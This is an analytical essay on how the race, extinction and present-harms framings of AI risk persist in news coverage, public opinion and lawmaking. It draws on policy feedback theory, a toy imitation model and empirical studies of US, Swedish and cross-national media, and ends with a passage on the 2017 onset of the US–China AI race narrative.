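# How framings of AI risk become self-sustaining in public debate and regulatory agendas

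## What it means for a framing to sustain itself

People disagree about how large the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are, but also about what they are, who causes them and what governments should do about them. A framing is a way of presenting an issue that selects a particular problem, cause, judgement and remedy together. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave this definition its standard form in 1993. Three framings of AI are common. The race framing presents AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. The extinction framing presents the risk as the possible loss of human control or the end of humanity. The present-harms framing presents the risk as harm that is already happening, such as bias, fraud, surveillance and job loss.

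A framing can last a long time for different reasons. New events may keep supporting it, or its original promoters may still be promoting it with the same funding. It may also sustain itself, meaning that its earlier use makes its later use more likely, because journalists and officials use it to interpret new events or because companies, agencies and campaign groups have come to depend on it. This last kind of persistence is hard to demonstrate, though easy to allege. It matters because framings shape the regulatory agenda, the set of problems and remedies that officials are actively considering at a given time.

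People can agree on the facts of an incident and still frame it in different ways. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used its programming tool against about thirty organisations. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The AI carried out most of the operation, with people stepping in at a few decision points, and the hackers got into a small number of their targets. The table gives three descriptions of the episode, written for this report as illustrations.

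| | Race framing | Extinction framing | Present-harms framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | China is turning AI against other countries | An AI system ran most of an attack with little human direction | Intruders broke into organisations that hold other people's data |
| Cause | A rival state can get at American technology | Developers build autonomous systems faster than they learn to control them | A company sold a tool that criminals could misuse |
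| Judgement | Falling behind would be the real failure | Building still more capable agents is reckless | The victims pay for a product from which others profit |
| Remedy | Cut off China's access and build stronger systems at home | Hold back more autonomous systems until control is reliable | Impose liability, security standards and duties to notify victims |

A legislator who learns about the incident from the first column will probably call a hearing on export controls. The witnesses will be experts on China, and the transcript will be one more document that presents AI as a race. Political scientists had a theory of this kind of loop well before AI became a public concern.

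### Two ways in which policies change politics

The theory grew out of studies of pensions, unemployment insurance and health care. Its central term, policy feedback, means the effect of an adopted policy on its own later politics. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, a review essay that later work still builds on, Pierson (1993) distinguished the resources and incentives that governments distribute through policies from the information and cues that policies give people for interpreting the political world.

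Material feedback works through money, jobs, contracts, costs and the organised groups these create. In Sweden, for example, the government put trade unions in charge of the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a practical reason to join a union. In countries that chose this design, union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level than elsewhere. In the United States, gaps in health cover for the elderly allowed the American Association of Retired Persons to recruit members by selling insurance. It became a lobby for the elderly that has no equal in other countries.

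Interpretive feedback works through the categories, cues and lessons that shape how people understand later events. Pierson argues that people have limited attention and can't weigh the pros and cons of every option, so they rely on shortcuts, many of which come from existing policies. Hugh Heclo, who studied social policy in Britain and Sweden, found that officials who had used social insurance against one risk tended to treat it as the natural answer to the next. Voters need simpler cues. They react to a policy when they notice its effect and can trace that effect to somebody's decision, and governments can design policies to make both harder. Harold Wilensky argued that a government can tax more heavily if it relies on indirect taxes, which shoppers barely notice, than if it relies on income tax.

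Either mechanism can act on government elites, on interest groups or on the mass public, which makes six possible pathways, and a single policy can have opposing effects through different ones. After the American Civil War, for example, the federal government paid pensions to Union veterans, which gave them a reason to organise. Their association, the Grand Army of the Republic, gained members as benefits expanded and set up a committee in Washington to lobby for more. But middle-class reformers saw the pensions as corrupt party patronage and turned against federal social spending in general, which held back similar policies until the 1930s.

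Pierson was wary of the interpretive half of this scheme. The lessons of the past are ambiguous, and Americans drew contrary ones from the Vietnam War and from the anti-poverty programmes of the same decade. The political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that people fit new information to what they already believe and ignore or distort the rest. If so, people may merely use a past policy to justify what they would have done anyway, so a convincing account has to show that the policy changed their behaviour. Pierson expected interpretive effects mainly where few people decide, where the subject is technical, and where officials are drafting options, the stage at which detailed knowledge matters most. AI regulation is technical enough to qualify, but it is no longer in the hands of a few people.

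### The word "welfare"

American arguments over poverty in the 1970s are a clear example of interpretive feedback. By then, "welfare" commonly meant Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash programme for poor families that gave caseworkers wide discretion over payments. In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed replacing it with the Family Assistance Plan, a modest form of guaranteed income that would also have covered poor families with a working parent. The House passed the plan in 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but the Senate defeated it. Officials under President Jimmy Carter later worked on related ideas, which also failed.

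Steensland (2006), in *Cultural categories and the American welfare state*, emphasizes categories of worth, especially the distinction between the deserving and the undeserving poor. These categories work through three mechanisms. The schematic mechanism is that people sort the poor this way without noticing. The discursive mechanism is that politicians use the categories in public argument. The institutional mechanism is that separate programmes for separate groups make the distinction a visible part of government.

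Existing programmes had sorted Americans into workers who had earned their benefits and welfare recipients who had not. A guaranteed income would have treated both alike. People had no ready category for it, so they classed it as welfare, the nearest one they had, and it took on welfare's bad reputation. Support fell and the proposals failed. The old programmes therefore survived, and so did the distinction between the two groups of poor people, which the next reformer would also face. In *The Failed Welfare Revolution* (2008), Steensland calls this interpretive feedback and contrasts it with the effects of resources and incentives.

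Canada came close to testing what would happen to a guaranteed income that escaped the welfare label. Between December 1974 and December 1977, Manitoba offered a guaranteed income called Mincome to every resident of the town of Dauphin. A family of four with no earnings received the equivalent of 19,500 dollars a year at 2014 prices. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned and ended at 39,000 dollars. At least 18 per cent of the people in and around the town drew money at some point. Calnitsky (2016), in *More Normal than Welfare*, examined what participants had written at the time and found little sign of stigma. Officials had presented the scheme as a contribution to science that would benefit all Canadians, and people said they had joined out of curiosity or to help with the research. Most of them refused to consider going on welfare. One man who described welfare as "accepting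 something for nothing" saw no contradiction in signing up for Mincome.

The comparison supports Steensland, but Mincome differed from welfare in more than its presentation. Applicants dealt with it by post, no caseworker searched their homes, and the same rules applied to workers and the unemployed. Calnitsky attributes Mincome's good reputation partly to uniform treatment and automatic payment, as well as to the framing. The evidence from Dauphin alone can't show how much renaming welfare would have achieved if its procedures had stayed the same.

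The plan's defeat in Washington also has other explanations. The economist David Henderson, who reviewed Steensland's book in the Cato Institute's *How We Dodged a Bullet*, regarded the defeat as a lucky escape. He found the objections of Nixon's own staff much more convincing than Steensland had. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the plan's leading advocate in the White House, had told Nixon that two weeks' growth in national product could nearly eliminate family poverty. Henderson rejected this claim, since the economy was growing at about 3 per cent a year and two weeks' growth came to roughly a tenth of one per cent of national product. Some opponents, then, may simply have thought the plan was bad. Martin Gilens, in *Why Americans Hate Welfare*, traced hostility to welfare to racial stereotypes, which are older than the programme. The House also passed the bill by a margin of 88 votes despite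 the label. The category probably reduced support for the reform, but the evidence doesn't establish that it decided the outcome.

In 1996 Congress put a lifetime limit on welfare payments and required recipients to work, which dealt directly with the features that the public most disliked. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell, 2012), a review of the literature, reports that Americans nevertheless became no warmer towards the programme, its recipients or the Democratic Party. Soss and Schram try to explain why in *Welfare reform as a failed political strategy*. The bad reputation of welfare outlived the rules that people had complained about, as one would expect of a self-sustaining framing. But the result also counts against the view that policies readily shape what the public believes, because a large change of policy failed to change attitudes. Campbell suggests that many people may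 never have learned of the reform, and that attitudes rest on early upbringing, group loyalties and party allegiance, which no change in programme rules can easily affect.

### Reinforcement, reversal and the shrinking menu

Feedback from a policy or framing is self-reinforcing if it strengthens that policy or framing, and self-undermining if it weakens it. The older terms, positive and negative feedback, have caused much confusion because historians of institutions called feedback positive when it held a policy in place, while researchers studying sudden policy change called it positive when it drove a policy further from where it had been.

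Political scientists now distinguish five broad mechanisms, each of which can run in either direction.

| Mechanism | Self-reinforcing form | Self-undermining form |
|---|---|---|
| Economic returns | People invest in the existing arrangement, so leaving it costs more each year | Returns stay flat or fall, and switching is cheap |
| Constituencies and mass opinion | Beneficiaries organise to defend what they receive | Losers organise, or the supporting coalition splits |
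| Information and interpretation | Busy officials leave a tolerable arrangement alone; the public thinks its clients deserving | A focusing event exposes failures; the public thinks its clients undeserving |
| Public finance | A dedicated source of revenue keeps a programme out of budget fights | Rising costs alarm the finance ministry, or the dedicated fund runs short |
| Administrative capacity | An agency has the skill to deliver and lobbies for more work | An agency fails at tasks it was never equipped for, and the public notices |

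The third row describes interpretive feedback. The other rows describe mainly material feedback, though mass opinion is partly both. A focusing event, which is a sudden event that forces officials and the public to attend to a problem, can strengthen or weaken a framing. An accident, for example, strengthens an AI framing that predicts accidents.

The balance between the two directions can shift over time. In Grace Skogstad's study of European biofuels, the policy at first built support among farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. As the effects of biofuels on land use and food prices became clearer, part of the coalition changed sides, and the European Union reduced its support without ending it. The wider public also often resists further change in the same direction. Christopher Wlezien found that Americans behave like a thermostat, wanting less government spending when spending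 is high and more when it is low. A framing that changes policy may therefore use up the public demand that helped it succeed.

Path dependence is a narrower idea than feedback. A process is path dependent when early choices make it harder to change course later. The economist Brian Arthur, writing about technologies, identified four conditions that favour it: large set-up costs, skills that improve with use, advantages in doing what others do, and expectations that fulfil themselves because people adopt the option they expect to win. Pierson applied the argument to public policy, with pensions as the main example. Since 1939 American workers have paid for the pensions of the generation before them. A move to private accounts would make one generation pay for both its parents' pensions and its own, so President Ronald Reagan could not privatise pensions on a large scale. Britain had no mature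 scheme of the same kind, so Margaret Thatcher's government could shift pensions towards private provision.

As a policy matures, the remedies under consideration narrow to adjustments of the existing approach, an effect called menu contraction. Specialists stop working on alternatives that nobody expects to adopt. Republicans narrowly failed to repeal President Barack Obama's health insurance law in 2017, largely because they could not agree on a replacement that would keep some twenty million people insured. The opposite, menu expansion, becomes more likely when a policy concentrates losses on groups that will fund a search for alternatives, when repairs keep failing, and when there are experts outside the circle that runs the policy. These pressures can break up an approach that looked permanent, as the history of nuclear power shows.

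Menu contraction is hard to observe because it leaves little evidence. Pierson noted that lock-in tends to take an issue out of politics altogether. People stop fighting over the abandoned option, so researchers find no dispute where there might have been one. They can address this by comparing the case with a place where the option stayed open, as Britain was for American pensions.

### What carries a framing

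All of this theory begins from policies. Feedback starts when a statute pays people, employs them, obliges them or sorts them into groups. A phrase in a speech does none of these things, so the theory can apply to a framing only once the framing has a carrier, meaning something durable that embodies it and has effects of its own.

A law is the strongest carrier of a framing because it can create the category through which people later see the issue. Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram, who study how policies define groups of people, give the example of drunk drivers. Without the force of law, they argue, the category would not exist or would carry no real stigma. An institution carries a framing through its name, its mandate and the professional interests of its staff. A budget line does so through the contractors and researchers whose income depends on it. A survey question is the weakest of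 the four because it provides nobody with an income. But when a pollster repeats the same question each year, the results can be compared, and journalists who report the changes also spread the question's wording.

The carriers of a framing can be private as well as public. In his history of American social policy, Jacob Hacker found that private health insurance and company pensions, which the government regulates and subsidises, shaped later politics much as public programmes did. AI companies' safety policies and testing arrangements could shape politics in the same way, provided that people outside the companies come to depend on them.

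The mechanism to look for also depends on the framing's carrier. An agency may keep its staff but lose the framing if ministers change its mission. A survey question may keep a framing in the news for years without creating any interest groups. A framing with no carrier may still persist because people imitate one another, but that is not policy feedback.

### A toy model of repetition

Imitation alone can produce surprisingly different histories, and a small urn model can describe the differences precisely. The model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. It starts with an archive of public statements about AI, each using either framing A or framing B. The share that uses A is x. The next statement uses A with probability f(x), then joins the archive, and the process repeats. When the archive holds n statements, the expected change in x at the next step is (f(x) − x)/(n +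 1). So x tends to rise when f(x) > x and fall when f(x) < x, and each new statement counts for less as the archive grows.

Suppose that every writer picks one earlier statement at random and copies its framing. Then f(x) = x, the expected change is zero, and nothing corrects an early imbalance that arises by chance. If the archive starts with one statement of each kind, every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the first new statement then uses A, framing A has a three in four chance of ending up with the majority. Chance matters less when the archive starts larger. With fifty statements of each kind, the long-run share will probably settle within ten percentage points of a half.

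Suppose instead that writers are more cautious, and each picks two earlier statements, copies them if they agree, and picks again if they don't. If x is framing A's share of earlier statements, the probability that the next statement uses A is f(x) = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²). At a share of 0.6 this is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, so A's lead tends to widen. An even split is unstable because any chance deviation can upset it, and eventually one framing takes over. The process is slow. On the average path, the archive has to grow almost elevenfold for A to rise from 60 to 90 per cent.

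In the third version, a writer consults the evidence with probability w and otherwise copies one earlier statement. The evidence supports A in a share q of cases, so f(x) = (1 − w)x + wq, and the expected change in x becomes w(q − x)/(n + 1). The gap between x and q eventually closes, but it shrinks roughly as n^(−w), so halving it requires the archive to grow by a factor of 2^(1/w). If every writer consults the evidence (w = 1), the archive must double. If one in ten does (w = 0.1), it must grow by a factor of 1,024, which would take an archive of a thousand statements to about a million.

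This process would be hard to tell apart from pure copying by looking only at the shares. With w = 0.1, a gap of 30 percentage points is still about 24 points after the archive has grown tenfold.

If old statements fade, so that each new one always has a weight of one in a thousand in what writers remember, then with w = 0.1 the gap halves after about 6,900 new statements, rather than the million needed when the archive keeps everything. Under pure copying, however, forgetting removes the stability that a long record provides. The share drifts at random until only one framing remains, and the chance that it is A equals A's present share. A carrier such as a definition in a statute counteracts forgetting, because every lawyer who applies the definition reads it, however old the debate that produced it.

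Funding can make q depend on x. A dominant framing attracts grants and contracts, which pay for studies that become part of the evidence writers consult. If q lies halfway between the share that independent evidence supports and the present share of A, the pull towards the independent evidence is half as strong, and at w = 0.1 the archive has to grow about a millionfold to halve the gap. If q equals x, the pull disappears and the model reduces to pure copying. If funders favour the leading framing more than in proportion to its lead, it can take over even though some writers always consult the evidence.

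Among other simplifications, the model has only two framings, while real debates have several, and it gives a presidential speech the same weight as a blog post. Its most useful lesson may be that no one could tell from the share of framing A over time whether facts, sponsors or imitation had kept it high. A lobby that issues statements in framing A at a steady rate, whatever others are saying, enters the equations exactly as evidence does, through w and q.

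### The test

Since persistence alone is such poor evidence, each of the cases that follow faces the same three questions:

1. Did the framing outlast the conditions that produced it?
2. Can a channel be traced from the earlier framing to the later one?
3. Do new evidence or the same sponsors explain its survival as well?

Researchers can judge whether a framing has outlasted its original conditions only after identifying the event, threat, rule or coalition that gave rise to it. If those conditions still hold, feedback is not yet needed to explain why the framing persists. American hostility to welfare is a good example of a framing that outlasted its conditions, since it survived the reform of the rules that people had named as their grievance.

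A channel is a sequence of steps that someone could document. For example, a later bill reuses an earlier definition, an agency hires for the mandate its founders wrote, or a pollster repeats a question and newspapers quote the result. Similar wording at two dates doesn't establish a channel, because two people can independently describe the same danger in the same words. By Pierson's standard, the earlier framing must also have changed what somebody did, not just helped them argue for it. A comparison case helps a great deal, and Dauphin comes close to being one for welfare.

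Most claims of self-reinforcement are never tested against the possibility that sponsors or new evidence kept the framing in place. For example, a country's powerful truckers and motorists might win a fuel tax reserved for roads, and road spending might still be high thirty years later. The reserved tax may have kept spending high, or the truckers may have stayed powerful throughout and would have got their roads without it. To separate these explanations, one can look for cases where a sponsor withdraws and the framing persists, or where people who owe the sponsor nothing adopt it. To test whether new evidence explains the persistence, one can check whether people who had never adopted the framing came to the same view when the facts changed.

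The answers will often be mixed, and they can differ between the mechanisms. The welfare framing outlasted the conditions it arose from, and the channel for interpretive feedback is plausible. But racial stereotypes and honest objections to the cost of reform explain part of the same history, so feedback is only a partial explanation. When a framing has outlived its origins and a channel is visible, but the original sponsors are still funding it, feedback is possible but unproven.

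## Who influences whom: news coverage, the public and lawmakers

A self-sustaining framing has to pass from one person to another. A company's press office might give it to a journalist, whose readers repeat it until a member of Congress picks it up. Researchers have measured parts of this route, mostly by counting words. Schiff (2024) tried to establish who follows whom in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*.

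Schiff collected three sets of American texts from January 2017 to December 2019: about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, to represent the public; 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress; and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Schiff then used keywords to look for three framings, and a text could count towards more than one. The innovation framing presents AI as a source of economic growth. The ethics framing covers safety as well as bias, inequality and accountability, so it is wider than the present-harms framing. The competition framing is close to the race framing.

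Over those three years, the ethics framing rose from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, and the competition framing rose from almost none to about a quarter. Among the public, the ethics framing rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8 per cent.

### Testing who leads

Schiff's main tool for studying the order of events was vector autoregression. An autoregression predicts a quantity from its own recent past. The vector version does this for several quantities at once and lets the past of each help to predict the others. With two weeks of history, the equation for Congress is:

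C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + e(t)

Here C(t) is the number of congressional messages about AI in week t, P and N are the counts for the public and the *New York Times*, and e(t) is the part of C(t) that the equation does not predict. The remaining letters are constants the researcher estimates from the data. If either p₁ or p₂ is not zero, the public's tweets from the previous two weeks improve the forecast of this week's congressional messages, and the public leads Congress in the statistical sense. The public and the newspaper have equations of the same form.

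Public attention to AI in general led congressional attention and accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of its variation, but Congress did not lead the public. Among the three framings, the public led Congress only on innovation. The newspaper may have led Congress a little, but the margin of error included zero.

Schiff also compared pairs of groups within the same week. The table gives the percentage change in one group's output when another group's output rises by one standard deviation, a typical swing. An asterisk marks results that would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no real relationship.

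| | All AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public to Congress | 22.4* | 20.2* | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| *New York Times* to Congress | 13.1* | 18.0* | 13.6 | 3.7 |
| Congress to *New York Times* | 8.5* | 9.0* | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Congress to public | 2.4* | 1.7* | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Schiff concludes that policymakers may listen to the public only when it talks about economics, but the figures support a weaker claim. The published p-values imply that the first-row estimates for innovation and ethics each have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, so the 7-point gap between them could easily be chance. The estimate for competition is just as imprecise. Congress sent only 187 messages in that framing in three years, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for innovation. The study found no evidence that the public pushed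 Congress towards the competition framing, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

The "public" in Schiff's study consists of people who put #AI in their tweets, who probably work in technology or follow it closely. An earlier study of 100 policy topics by Pablo Barberá and colleagues found that the general public did not lead Congress, although more attentive groups did, modestly. Schiff presents the AI result as a departure from that finding, but it may be another case of an attentive group leading Congress.

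### Why coming first is not proof

A vector autoregression can show the public leading Congress when both are responding to the same event. Suppose a company releases a striking AI product on a Monday. Enthusiasts tweet about it that afternoon, and members of Congress comment the following week, after their staff have drafted and cleared statements. The tweets come first and predict the statements, but the members would have commented on the product even if nobody had tweeted.

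Expectations can mislead in a similar way. If a committee announces a hearing for the end of the month, people will tweet about it before the members do, although the committee's plans prompted both groups' tweets. A lobbying campaign that reaches journalists, activists and legislators at different speeds would also look like influence passing from one group to the next. Schiff's models leave out lobbying, elections and focusing events, and Schiff warns against reading the results as firmly causal.

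Schiff argues that an outside cause is less likely where the influence looks one-sided, as it does between the public and Congress. But the same-week percentages can't support this argument, because a correlation within a week is the same in both directions. The p-values for the two directions are almost identical, at 0.003 and 0.002. The percentages differ mainly because weekly counts of a few congressional messages vary far more, relative to their average, than weekly counts of 31,000 tweets. Only the vector autoregression provides evidence about which group moved first, and differences in reaction speed can distort the apparent order.

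A more convincing test would use a change in public attention unrelated to Congress or AI news, such as a long Twitter outage. If congressional messages about AI then dropped, tweets would probably be part of what prompts them. Even that would only show influence over a few weeks, but a self-sustaining framing has to last for years.

### What newspapers print, and who supplies it

Researchers at CSET, a think tank on technology and security at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, published between 2012 and 2019, for the race framing, which describes AI development as a contest. The number of articles using it grew, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most used the contest to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for change. The Americans who argued this way were most often from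 technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 325 American news sources and 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. It compared four framings: competition, killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. In 2020 competition appeared 728 times, about as often as the other three combined. But only 2.6 per cent of all the articles used any of the four. Most of the rest, such as routine financial reports, had no identifiable framing.

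Estimates of how often the competition framing appears in the news depend heavily on the method. Schiff found competition keywords in 3,957 *New York Times* articles from three years, while Imbrie and colleagues found the competition framing in the same newspaper 105 times in nine years. Schiff counted any article that mentioned artificial intelligence and contained a keyword anywhere, so a long report on trade with China could qualify through a single reference to AI. Imbrie and colleagues counted only cases where the competition word appeared within 20 characters of the reference to AI. Claims that the race framing dominates the news, or hardly appears there, are therefore difficult to assess without knowing which kind of count they rely on.

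The biggest single source in the larger search was PR Newswire, which distributes announcements written by companies and other organisations. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it supplied 30 per cent of the uses of the competition framing and 45 per cent of the uses of the gold-rush framing, compared with 11 per cent for the world without work and under 8 per cent for killer robots. Much of the apparent press enthusiasm for competition and riches was therefore publicity that companies had written themselves.

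These announcements also blur what "competition" means. The search terms included "strategic advantage", so a software firm's promise to give its customers an advantage through AI could be counted alongside a warning about Beijing. Articles in the competition framing mentioned Google more than any other organisation. The total therefore overstates how often Americans read that their country was racing China.

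Imbrie and colleagues suggest that the competition framing may have spread from specialist to general readers. They argue that it became entrenched in foreign-policy publications between 2012 and 2015, and that general outlets then converged on it. A feedback account needs a channel of this kind, but the evidence again shows only which came first. Between 2015 and 2020 China also published a national AI strategy and the United States restricted technology exports, and general newspapers would have covered both regardless of what *Foreign Affairs* published.

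Newspapers also publish articles by outsiders. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces from leading Swedish newspapers published between 2000 and October 2023. It found 74 that were really about AI, and the number rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT. Academics wrote 31, people in companies 15, politicians 14 and campaign groups 10. People from companies and universities wrote the remaining four together.

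Of the 74 pieces, 32 did not make risk a central point, 31 dealt with concrete near-term risks and 11 with hypothetical or existential ones. No politician, campaign group or computer scientist wrote about existential risk in these pieces, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11. With numbers this small, a single persistent author can act as a framing's sponsor and keep it in a country's newspapers without any feedback.

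Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite leads the Swedish debate, but their evidence shows only who writes most often, not who persuades readers. Only one person classified each article, so the distinction between near-term and existential risk depends on individual judgement. Swedish politicians may have written little because the European Union was drafting the law that would apply in Sweden.

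### Different countries, different parties

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest comparison of the AI risks that newspapers report, covering 27 countries. It used a language model, GPT-4o, to summarise and classify the harms described in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Among the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 50.6 per cent mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 per cent mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent.

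These percentages are rough. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from retrieving about three-quarters of the articles they had selected. The categories GPT-4o assigned often did not exactly match those chosen by human readers, and in about 15 per cent of test cases they were plainly wrong. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, since no plausible error would move existential risk from 7 per cent to the top.

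The same researchers used a different classification for six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 per cent of South African articles on AI risk but only 25.1 per cent of Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse appeared least often in American newspapers, at 31.1 per cent, compared with 38.6 per cent in Australia. These worries differed even though the technology was the same and often came from the same few American companies, so local conditions and journalism must shape a good deal of the coverage.

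In the United States, right-leaning outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental harms in 25.7 per cent of their articles on AI risk, compared with 36.7 per cent for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets reported discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36.1 per cent of articles compared with 24.9 per cent, but the two groups covered different kinds of cases. Right-leaning outlets largely reported that chatbots favoured the left and that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match.

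Both groups of outlets presented AI as biased, but they disagreed about who was harmed and who was to blame, and presumably about the remedy. They shared a topic but little else that defines a framing. A study that counts topics would record this as agreement. It could also miss one side taking over the other's vocabulary for a different purpose.

### What readers do with it

Experiments can show cause more directly than counts of newspaper articles, because the researcher decides who reads what. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. Some participants read a text that presented AI as social progress, and others read one that presented it as Pandora's box. The progress group was more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. The researchers also showed participants pictures of virtual assistants,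 personal robots or menacing machines from films, or no picture at all, but this made no difference.

A single text can therefore shift readers' opinions at least until they finish a questionnaire. This does not establish how long the effect lasts or whether it holds for news readers, who meet rival framings and choose their own outlets. If partisan coverage were steadily shaping views of AI, Republicans and Democrats should by now hold clearly different ones. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that ideology and media habits predicted views of climate science much better than views of AI.

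People's own comparisons for AI are just as varied. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and collected more than 12,000 responses over twelve months. AIhub reported that Myra Cheng, presenting the work, said no single metaphor dominated. If most people copied the framing they met most often, as in the cautious version of the urn model, their answers should have begun to converge.

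People who work with AI may depend more on ready-made framings. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They used a statistical model of word meanings to find recurring topics in the texts and then asked the professionals about them. The interviewees struggled to keep up with new information, talk to people outside their field, decide who was responsible for AI's effects and weigh competing goals, and they used framings to cope. They disagreed mainly about how developers should build AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to slow it down.

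This fits Pierson's argument that people with limited attention rely on shortcuts, and extends it to experts. Anthis and colleagues also warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to familiar framings. But the interviews can't show that professionals got their framings from the press. The interviewers took most of their prompts from the newspaper and Twitter topics, so the responses were bound to resemble those topics to some extent, even though participants could raise other ideas.

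### One metaphor against many

Legislators hear many of these arguments from companies, campaigners and civil servants in committee hearings. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024), a talk at Cambridge, describes an analysis of more than 300,000 words about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of the material came from such hearings. Stone, who also advises organisations on their messaging, sorted the language by underlying metaphor into 22 types. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) later set out the method formally, because earlier studies of metaphor in politics had used inconsistent definitions.

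Industry speakers kept to one metaphor, the race. It implies that the prize is worth winning, that the contest has already begun and that rules exist to keep it fair, so the question of whether to compete at all does not come up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told American senators that companies were racing to be first and that testing should happen at regular checkpoints. This race is between companies and need not involve China. Civil servants preferred the looser metaphor of a journey, with steps and milestones but no stated destination. Campaigners and academics used many metaphors, including war, journeys, ecosystems and buildings, and often combined several.

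Stone concludes that legislators, who hear both officials and companies talk about making progress, may assume that the two want the same thing. Stone also concludes that campaigners' warnings strengthen the race framing among the public. Because campaigners talk of war without naming a convincing enemy, listeners settle on a foreign state such as China and end up cheering for their own country's companies.

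Stone observed the difference in consistency in the texts but inferred the effects on listeners. The talk gives no counts to show how large the difference was. The sample includes social media comments on the same proceedings, and Stone lists the public's favourite metaphors there as war, myth, machines and transactions. Industry's metaphor, the race, is not on that list, though it should have appeared in those comments if it had won the public over.

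Stone also cites an experiment in which about 500 people read the same crime statistics. Those who saw crime described as a beast tended to want more police and prisons, while those who saw it described as a virus leaned towards social reform. The experiment suggests that a consistent metaphor can change which remedies people prefer, but it did not expose participants to several competing metaphors, which legislators encounter in a hearing.

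### How a framing could stay in the news

Journalists on a deadline turn to sources who answer quickly and speak in quotable phrases. Companies and governments employ press officers to do this. In the articles that Imbrie and colleagues studied, political leaders and technology executives were the people named most often, well ahead of academics. A reporter new to the subject reads the old stories, finds these names and phrases, and calls the same people. If those people also repeat one metaphor, it becomes the familiar way to describe AI and the easiest to put in a headline. Lawmakers then use it in speeches, which journalists report.

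Each step is plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Companies and officials supply statements in a framing | Shown. Imbrie and colleagues counted many uses in press releases, and Stone found the race metaphor throughout industry testimony |
| Reporters carry the framing over into their own articles | Assumed. None of these studies followed wording from a release or an interview into a news report |
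| Readers take it up | Shown for a single text in an experiment, assumed for years of ordinary news |
| Lawmakers respond to the press and the public | Correlation only, for AI in general and for innovation, in Schiff's data from 2017 to 2019 |
| Lawmakers' words return to the press | Correlation only, again in general and for innovation |
| Each round makes the next more likely | Assumed |

The second step would be the easiest to check. Researchers could take distinctive phrases from a company's press releases and look for them in later articles that do not quote the company. They could then see whether the phrases still appear after the company changes its message, as they should if the framing is self-sustaining.

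The killer-robots framing shows how hard the last step is to judge. In 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was actively seeking press coverage, it was almost as common as the competition framing. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four, at 0.2 per cent of AI articles. Its share fell largely because newspapers were publishing many more articles about AI. The framing still appeared 96 times that year, well above its average of 53 a year since 2012. The drop in share could therefore be misread as the framing fading once its sponsors lost press attention. General readers would rarely have seen it in 2020, but a diplomat who followed autonomous weapons would have found more of it than in a typical earlier year.

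## The AI race with China, 2017 to 2026

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the whole plan available in English within two weeks. The translators' commentary, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), treated the ambition as serious but also described a commercial craze, in which investors' schedules were full of meetings with chatbot start-ups and the Shanghai metro carried advertisements for English lessons taught by AI.

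China's ambition got most of the attention in Washington. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation published in May 2026, dates American fears of losing to China from 2017. CSET's searches of earlier coverage found that the language was older. But after 2017, anyone who used it could cite an official Chinese document.

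Technology companies soon used the idea of an AI race with China for their own purposes. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

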